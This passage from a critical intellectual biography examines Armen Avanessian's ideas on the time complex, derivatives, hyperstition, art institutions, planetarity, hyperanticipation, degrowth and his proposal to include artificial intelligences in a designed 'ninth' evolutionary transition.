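Avanessian's main theoretical collaborator during these years was Suhail Malik, who writes on art and finance and teaches at Goldsmiths. In 2016 they published *Genealogies of Speculation*, a collection of essays exploring a speculative side of the philosophy of recent decades, including poststructuralism. In the same year they edited *The Time Complex*, which opens with a conversation they held in Berlin that January.

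In *The Time Complex*, Avanessian and Malik claim that time has changed direction, so that the future now happens before the present. This is a claim about explanation rather than physics. They think that to understand why a bank or a police force does something today, one should look first at the future it anticipates.

Malik's argument starts from the size of modern societies, which depend more on systems, infrastructures and networks than on individual people. The present is special to people because it's when they feel and perceive things. A trading system doesn't experience anything, and it can use records and forecasts equally well. As such systems take over more of the organising, the present loses its priority.

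Avanessian's examples mostly begin with "pre-". In a pre-emptive strike, an army bombs a place and afterwards finds the enemy it expected there. Predictive policing differs from watching a security camera, which mostly records what people are doing or have done. He also expected shops to send customers goods they hadn't ordered, chosen so well by algorithm that customers would have no reason to return them. Malik adds words that begin with "post-". People call things postmodern or post-internet because the old terms no longer fit, so the present is also the future of a past it has outgrown.

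Some of these examples are an odd basis for saying that the past no longer determines the present. Police forecasts come largely from records of past crimes, and a shop's forecasts from past purchases, so what seems to arrive from the future is mostly an extrapolation from the past.

Derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, are a better example. Malik compares them with a factory, whose owner builds the plant, pays the workers and makes the product before selling it, so the profit depends on things that have already happened. With a derivative, traders use a price that doesn't exist yet to make a profit now.

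Suppose a dealer sells someone the right to buy wheat in three months at today's price. If traders start to expect a bad harvest, that right immediately becomes more valuable, and the dealer will probably buy some wheat now as protection. This raises today's price, even though the harvest hasn't failed and may never fail. Malik, drawing on the sociologist Elena Esposito, says the present is then no longer the one you started with. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike, which is meant to eliminate a possible future, whereas the trader responds to a possible future and leaves it open.

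Avanessian finds the same structure in grammar, where his work with Hennig had begun. "Every past was a future" and "every future will be a past" are both true, and neither refers to the present. He also uses grammar to criticize the version of the time complex that banks and police forces run. They treat the future in the indicative, as the one thing that will happen, and so produce an "automatized future". An open future belongs to the conjunctive, "I could go". To move from "I could go" to "I go", someone has to obey a hidden command, "Go!"

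Malik doubts that grammar can explain so much. Derivatives and computer networks also organise time, and they aren't human languages, so he wants a wider "grammar" that covers infrastructure. They also disagree about capitalism, which Avanessian thinks closes off the future and Malik thinks makes it less certain. Malik is right about grammar, at least, because the wheat example works without any reference to tense.

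### Was it ever different?

Feldhaus asked Avanessian in late 2015 whether things had ever really been different. Avanessian granted that prices had always been assumptions about the future that then affected the present, but said that we now live in a "derivatives paradigm", in which the rhythm of high-frequency trading determines the nature of our time.

This answer is about speed and scale. Merchants in Osaka were trading rice futures in the eighteenth century, and Malik says in the dialogue that the change is "not absolutely new". It's plausible that far more of life now depends on forecasts, and that machines act on them before anyone has time to think. But that would mean an old commercial practice has spread, which is a much smaller claim than that time has changed direction. It is also more useful, because someone could check it by counting how many decisions in a hospital or a bank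 depend on a forecast.

Feldhaus also suspected him of "neo-mania", the habit of thinking one's own age decisive. Avanessian said he didn't for a moment believe that his time was especially significant. He went straight on to say that post-war capitalism had stopped functioning, that there were no longer any sovereign nation states, and that the coming years would show whether the capitalist economy was over for good. These claims seem to contradict his denial. The one about states also became less convincing in 2020, when governments across the world closed their borders within weeks.

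### What would come after contemporary art

For Avanessian and Malik, "contemporary" art is a symptom of the failure to understand the time complex. The political right responds to the time complex by appealing to the past. The left treats the present as the place to resist, and contemporary artists do the same when they offer viewers an intense experience in the here and now. Malik adds that these artists love "potential" but are afraid of realising any of it. So art can have highly critical content and still serve as a plaything for the rich.

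Post-contemporary art would start from a possible future and try to bring it about. Avanessian coins the word *Zukunftsgenossenschaft*, comradeship with the future, to replace *Zeitgenossenschaft*, the German for contemporaneity. He compares this to a clock that runs fast, which gets ahead of the official time rather than just doing the same thing more quickly.

In practice, he looked to the distribution of art for the change. He told A*Desk in 2017 that a few large galleries and auction houses controlled prices, regardless of what the works were about. He said "post-internet" artists, who made work about life online, could have broken this control by distributing their art online, as musicians did on SoundCloud. Instead, they had gone back to making unique gallery objects, which he likened to good vinyl records. He declined to say what a better system would look like, explaining that he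 was not a fortune-teller.

That's fair for most critics to say, but awkward for someone who tells people to think from the future. His hope for the internet also looks doubtful after the 2021 NFT boom, when art sold online in large quantities but buyers and auction houses used the technology to create new unique objects to speculate on.

### Summer school and *Hyperstition*

In 2014 Avanessian ran a summer school in Berlin with the philosophers Reza Negarestani and Pete Wolfendale. Both are more interested in reason than most speculative realists are, and think people can use it to revise the rules they live by. If the members of Laboria Cuboniks did meet there, the school had more lasting effects than anything else in this part of his career.

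Some of its participants appear in *Hyperstition* (2015), the film he made with the director Christopher Roth. CalArts compares a hyperstition to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a bank run, for instance, people hear a false rumour that a bank is failing, take out their money and so make it fail. A hyperstition can even start as an open fiction that nobody believes. William Gibson made up "cyberspace" for his stories in the 1980s, and some of his readers later helped to build something like it. Avanessian sees this as a small-scale example of the time complex.

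The concept has an obvious weakness, because we remember cyberspace and forget the thousands of fictions that changed nothing. Without an account of why some fictions work and others don't, it's hard to make a hyperstition on purpose, even though it's easy to find them afterwards. Avanessian still seems to be trying to make one, since Zeppelin Universität's *Avanessian Bibliographie 2024* (2024) lists a book of letters to his son as forthcoming in 2035.

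The film runs for 100 minutes, including an eight-minute break. In *HYPERSTITION*, Roth lists a cast that includes Ray Brassier, Iain Hamilton Grant, Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek, with shorter appearances by Negarestani, Nick Land and Slavoj Žižek. Malik appears "in 2026", which was then eleven years away. Kahn, in a playful *DIS Magazine* introduction to the film's trailers, also titled *HYPERSTITION*, adds the footballer Philipp Lahm and the novelist J. G. Ballard, who had died in 2009. Avanessian showed the film at CalArts that October in the first session of a course called "Thinking from the Future".

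One scene troubled Feldhaus. Students from the summer school are in the Merve offices when they hear that police have surrounded a building in Kreuzberg, where refugees have barricaded themselves on the roof, and they want to do something. The film then shows the American theorist Steven Shaviro standing outside the building and talking theory, which Feldhaus thought had nothing to do with what was going on inside. Avanessian answered that he and Roth had wanted to show the basic inadequacy of intellectual work, and that Shaviro was talking about how nobody can know what the next minute will bring. The first answer is honest, but the second supports Feldhaus's objection, because the refugees already knew how uncertain their situation was.

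### A gallery festival, a secret service and a theatre

Avanessian supplied the theme, "Tomorrow Today", for the 2015 edition of curated by_vienna, a festival for which commercial galleries in Vienna invite outside curators. In his dialogue with Avanessian, Malik reads the title as a short statement of the time complex. But the festival changed little by the standard Avanessian later set in the A*Desk interview, since the exhibitions still took place in commercial galleries, with support from the city's business agency.

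At the end of that year, he told Feldhaus as an "exclusive secret" that he was going to found an intelligence service in public. *Discreet* ran at the Akademie der Künste in Berlin from 22 June to 11 July 2016, as part of the ninth Berlin Biennale. Avanessian created it with Alexander Martos. Roth collaborated, and Markus Miessen provided the stage. They brought together people from art, technology, law, finance and hacktivism, hoping to build a political tool as well as an exhibit.

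The most concrete result was probably Art Leak 3000, an online forum for writing anonymously about art, which *Spike* set up at Discreet's invitation. In *Überschrift*, Avanessian complains that hardly anyone writes a properly argued negative review, because reviewers may one day need help from the people they criticize. An anonymous forum removes that fear, but it also removes the responsibility for one's own thinking that he demands in the same book.

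At the Volksbühne theatre in Berlin, he ran a series of evenings on theory called "Armen Avanessian & Enemies", which the Thomas Mann House described in 2019 as weekly. The title fits his remark to Feldhaus that anger put him in a good mood and made him productive. By 2017, according to the author note in *Para Academia Poetics of Existence*, he was increasingly working as a "post-contemporary artist".

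### *Miamification* and *Future Metaphysics*

*Miamification* (2017) explores these ideas in Florida. Les presses du réel, a French distributor, describes it as an inventory of the self, written in the second person, that mixes thoughts about the art world with questions about the digital age. The "you" fits the subject, because online shops address their customers in the same way. In the dialogue with Malik, Avanessian had already said that companies' algorithms identify people's needs before people recognize them. He didn't think this was necessarily bad, but wanted people to learn to deal with it more actively. He overestimated the algorithms, at least for shopping, since most customers still choose what they order ten years later.

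In *Metaphysik zur Zeit* (2018), published in English as *Future Metaphysics* (2019), Avanessian moves from digital technology's effect on one person to its effect on basic concepts. The German title can mean metaphysics "at the moment" or "on the subject of time". He asks how new technologies have changed old philosophical distinctions, such as the one between a substance and its accidents. After 2021 he turned to forecasts and what he calls hyperanticipation.

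## Media theory and planetary ethics at Zeppelin University since 2021

Zeppelin University, a small private university in Friedrichshafen on Lake Constance, appointed Avanessian to its chair of media theory in September 2021. He had aimed his criticism in *Overwrite* at the research university on the Berlin model, and Zeppelin is a different kind of university. In Zeppelin University's *Professor Dr. Armen Avanessian takes over as Chair of Media Theory* (2021), he says he wants to work on social issues where technology, politics and business meet, and calls the university "predestined" for this. The university's website still listed him as holding the chair in August 2026. He doesn't seem to have published a new book that year.

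### Standards, platforms and the planet

Avanessian announced that he would research conflict and the infrastructure behind digital media, including platforms and logistics. The ten theses on the chair's page at Zeppelin University, illustrated by Andreas Töpfer, deal in large part with this infrastructure. Five of the theses are quotations from other writers, and the rest are presumably Avanessian's own.

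He argues there that technical formats, standards, platforms and logistics act as institutions that set the direction of economic and cultural life. His idea of an institution includes schools and bridges, but also the values and expectations that people share when they act together. The shipping container is a good example, though not his. Hardly anyone voted on its dimensions, but ports, lorries and warehouses all over the world have to fit them, and people now take cheap goods from other continents for granted.

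In one of the quotations, the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler says that norms are tied to constants in nature, like the metre of the French Revolution, which its inventors based on the size of the Earth. After 1880, he says, Europeans found themselves in an "empire of standards". This emphasis on infrastructure is closer to Malik's position in his 2016 dialogue with Avanessian than to Avanessian's own.

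The other theses mostly concern the planet. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty calls on academics to look beyond their disciplines because the climate crisis has so many dimensions. The geographer Kathryn Yusoff criticizes talk of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human influence. She objects that people who use the term have suddenly noticed environmental harm to white liberal communities, after a long history in which others knowingly exported it to black and brown ones. Avanessian concludes that media theorists should stop separating cultural history from natural history. He also wants them to include "other (intelligent) actors" in the production of knowledge, but does not specify which ones.

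### *Konflikt* and *Flüchtigkeitsmanagement*

Ullstein, a much bigger and more popular publisher than Merve, published *Konflikt* in 2022. According to *Konflikt* (2023), a notice by the arts festival steirischer herbst for a reading in Graz, Avanessian argues that people talk about conflict far too much and understand it badly, and that it deserves a more positive view. He thinks we must understand our future conflicts before we can solve present social problems.

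Pensions would be a plausible example of dealing with a future conflict in the present. In an ageing country, workers and pensioners will probably quarrel in 2045 over how much one group should pay for the other, and a government that starts the quarrel now has more ways to settle it. But a pre-emptive military strike, one of Avanessian's examples of the time complex, does this too. His positive view of conflict may separate the two cases, since he seems to want people to have the conflict earlier, not to prevent it.

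*Flüchtigkeitsmanagement* ("managing ephemerality", 2023) has 33 very short chapters, which move from contemporary art through technology, economics, management and storytelling to politics. According to the publisher's description, Avanessian thinks that ephemerality has changed in nature this century, because it increasingly affects immaterial things and has become a profitable business. His topics include software updates, pop-up shops and agile management.

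Avanessian contrasts the present with modernity. One chapter deals with Baudelaire, who in the 1860s described art as half fleeting and contingent, half eternal. Avanessian asks whether digital technology now forces us to think of a pure ephemerality, with nothing fixed as its counterpart.

That is doubtful, because what is fleeting for a user often depends on lasting storage somewhere else. A photo that vanishes from a phone after a day has passed through a company's data centre, and an NFT, which Avanessian discusses under artistic scarcity, has value only because a permanent register records its owner. The political chapters also rely on a pun between *flüchtig* (fleeting) and *Flüchtling* (refugee), so the book moves from shops that close after a weekend to people fleeing a changing climate. But many refugees spend years in one camp, which is not fleeting.

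### Planetarity

Avanessian wrote *Planeten Denken* ("thinking planets", 2024) with the philosopher and poet Daniel Falb. Avanessian told Belsunces that Falb constantly comes up with new concepts. Zeppelin Universität's bibliography leaves out Falb's name, probably by mistake, since the same entry misspells the title.

Scholars use "planetarity" for the way human beings now interact with their planet. Mining, farming and burning fuel have changed it geologically as well as ecologically, and global data collection systems let researchers follow the changes as they happen. In *Planeten denken*, Avanessian and Falb try to give the term a firmer theoretical basis. They take this basis from astrobiology, the study of how life begins and survives on Earth and possibly elsewhere, and treat a planet as a process in time instead of a place.

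On this view, life and the planet develop together. Oxygen is the standard example. Earth's early atmosphere had almost none until bacteria released it as waste more than two billion years ago, and this oxygen eventually made animals possible. Avanessian tells Belsunces that all living beings, not only humans, can change a planet in this way.

For the same reason, he finds the usual names for the present too narrow. "Anthropocene" puts the blame on all humans, although only a specific kind of human caused global warming, while "Capitalocene" puts it on capitalism but still leaves out the effect of life in general. He also says "there is no climate change", because climate always changes. He still recognizes the danger, and warns in the same interview that we are knowingly about to produce a sixth mass extinction. But the remark is careless, because much of the danger comes from the speed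 of the warming, and he and Falb themselves write that the Earth's own time has radically accelerated.

They also suggest that intelligence, however rare, might be a regular feature of the planet. Avanessian mentions the Rare Earth hypothesis, which holds that complex life needs an unlikely combination of conditions that few planets have. With only one known inhabited planet, nobody can tell whether living planets tend to produce intelligence or whether it arose here by accident.

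### Living with forecasts for 2100

Avanessian and Falb use "hyperanticipation" to describe living with constant model-based forecasts of population, climate, the oceans and economic output for 2030, 2050 or 2100. The concept extends the time complex to longer timescales. A wheat options trader looks a few months ahead, while these models cover a lifetime or more and astrobiologists think in billions of years. Avanessian adds that this time the forecasts aren't a product of "evil capitalism".

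The curves become personal, Avanessian points out, because they often include the year in which the person looking at them is likely to die. He would be 77 in 2050, and a child born when the book came out would be about 76 in 2100. Someone considering a thirty-year mortgage near the coast, or wondering whether to have children, can hardly avoid comparing their own plans with the same dates. The book describes this by calling planetarity "almost synonymous with intimacy", in the translation in Burg Hülshoff's *GegenwartsErde*.

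Avanessian calls the models realistic, unlike religious visions of a last judgement, and describes us as the first generation to be "overwhelmed with these facts". This conflates facts with scenarios. Demographers can already count many of the people who will be alive in 2060, but climate modellers calculate several scenarios for 2100, each depending on emissions until then. In the grammatical terms he used with Malik, those scenarios belong to the conjunctive. Reading them as facts leads to the "automatized future" he had warned against.

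### Degrowth at 97 per cent

Supporters of degrowth want to reduce production and consumption, above all in rich countries, until they fit within ecological limits. Avanessian tells Belsunces that he agrees with them "in 97%", and plays devil's advocate for the rest. He notes that fifty years after the Club of Rome's 1972 warning about growth, governments still haven't followed its advice. He also thinks degrowth tends to idealise the past and can turn into resentment. As in his defence of accelerationism, he blames markets for holding back cleaner energy and a fairer distribution of wealth.

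He also argues that growth is a fact and that any programme has to start from it. There are more and more people, and they live longer, even though this comes at the expense of other species.

Belsunces answers that degrowth's supporters want prosperity within limits, not a return to anything, and that they use data to show that economic growth and well-being are less closely linked than people assume. His argument is the stronger one. Degrowth economists don't propose to shrink lifespans or the population, so Avanessian's fact about growth doesn't count against them. Avanessian fairly points out that degrowth has gone fifty years without success, but the same is true of most plans for life after capitalism, including his own. Avanessian then retreats to the milder claim that "degrowth" may be an unhelpful metaphor, which suggests that much of the missing 3% is about the name.

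The Club of Rome's forecasts also complicate his account of hyperanticipation. Its researchers used a computer model, as he says himself, and their curves already ran to 2100. Such forecasts have therefore existed for at least half a century, though ordinary people began to come across them every day only more recently.

### The planetary imperative

Belsunces's harder objection is that hyperanticipation resembles longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. He calls longtermism dangerous because its supporters would accept the suffering or death of millions for the sake of humanity's potential. Most longtermists would reject that description, but even so, someone who thinks in billions of years may easily lose sight of people whose rights nobody respects today. Belsunces also asks what place is left for care, meaning and belonging.

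Avanessian answers the charge of neglecting the living by pointing to unequal life expectancies around the world, which he regards as the core of social and existential injustice. He wants to equalise them while keeping the Earth's own future as open as possible, and he rejects any wish to shrink humanity to half its size or less. This is a good answer, because closing the gap of around thirty years between the longest-lived and shortest-lived countries would help poor people now. But he doesn't say what should happen if the two aims conflict, such as when a poor country needs cheap fossil energy to build hospitals, and he leaves the question about care and meaning largely unanswered.

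Avanessian bases the reply on what he calls a planetary imperative, modelled on Kant, that nobody should act in a way that harms the conditions and evolutionary possibilities of future life on the planet. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a similar principle in 1979 to protect genuine human life. Avanessian extends the protection to all life, including microbes.

That extension is a problem because evolution has continued after every mass extinction so far, and the one that killed the dinosaurs allowed mammals to diversify. A rule that protects evolutionary possibilities therefore doesn't clearly forbid such a catastrophe, although Avanessian obviously wants it to. He also says that the imperative is neither ethical nor political and follows from what planets are capable of. But planets are equally capable of being lifeless, as most known ones seem to be, so he needs another reason to prefer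 living ones.

### Artificial intelligence and the next transition

In the interview, AI is among the technologies that produce the forecasts, and Avanessian hopes it will also be part of the next major evolutionary transition. He borrows the idea of such transitions from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who listed eight, including those from single cells to bodies and from primate groups to human societies with language. Avanessian wants people to design the ninth consciously. It would include non-human and artificial intelligences and lead to a political order very different from today's parliaments.

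None of the first eight transitions had a designer, and in many of them the parts lost their independence. A skin cell, for example, can't leave the body and reproduce on its own, as its single-celled ancestors could. Anyone who wants a democratic version of such a transition should explain what human beings would have to give up and who would decide.

Avanessian develops the idea further in *Planetarische Ethik* (2025). According to the publisher's description and contents list, which reveal little of his argument, he treats climate change and AI as connected crises that nobody can understand separately. He abbreviates them jointly as KKI, from the German *Klimawandel* and *KI*. He wants an ethics that serves as a tool for bringing about the next transition. It should avoid both "technodeterminist hubris", the belief that technology settles the future whatever people choose, and the animism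 of posthumanists who find a soul or a will in everything.

He rewrites Kant's four questions accordingly. "What can I know?" becomes what we learn from the knowledge of other intelligences, and "What should I do?" becomes how we act together and with whom. "What may I hope?" becomes how we anticipate, and "What is the human being?" becomes what life is.

One chapter is headed "All intelligence collective". If all intelligence is collective, the distinction Avanessian and Hennig had drawn between programs and people in *One + One* probably matters less, since a person and a program could both contribute to the same thinking.

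Another heading refers to an infinite extension of rights and duties, and the description mentions reciprocity between them. For AI, this could mean that a system with rights would also have obligations. Reciprocity is an awkward condition for the rest of nature, because a frog can't have duties. It is also risky for AI, because if a system owes people something, the company that built it may claim to owe them less. Avanessian and Hennig had themselves demanded that politics start by asking who made each fiction.

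Avanessian doesn't discuss AI risk, regulation or alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) in either the interview or the theses. The description and contents list of *Planetarische Ethik* don't mention them either. His proposal raises all three, since people would need a way to know which artificial intelligences they could trust with a share in political decisions.
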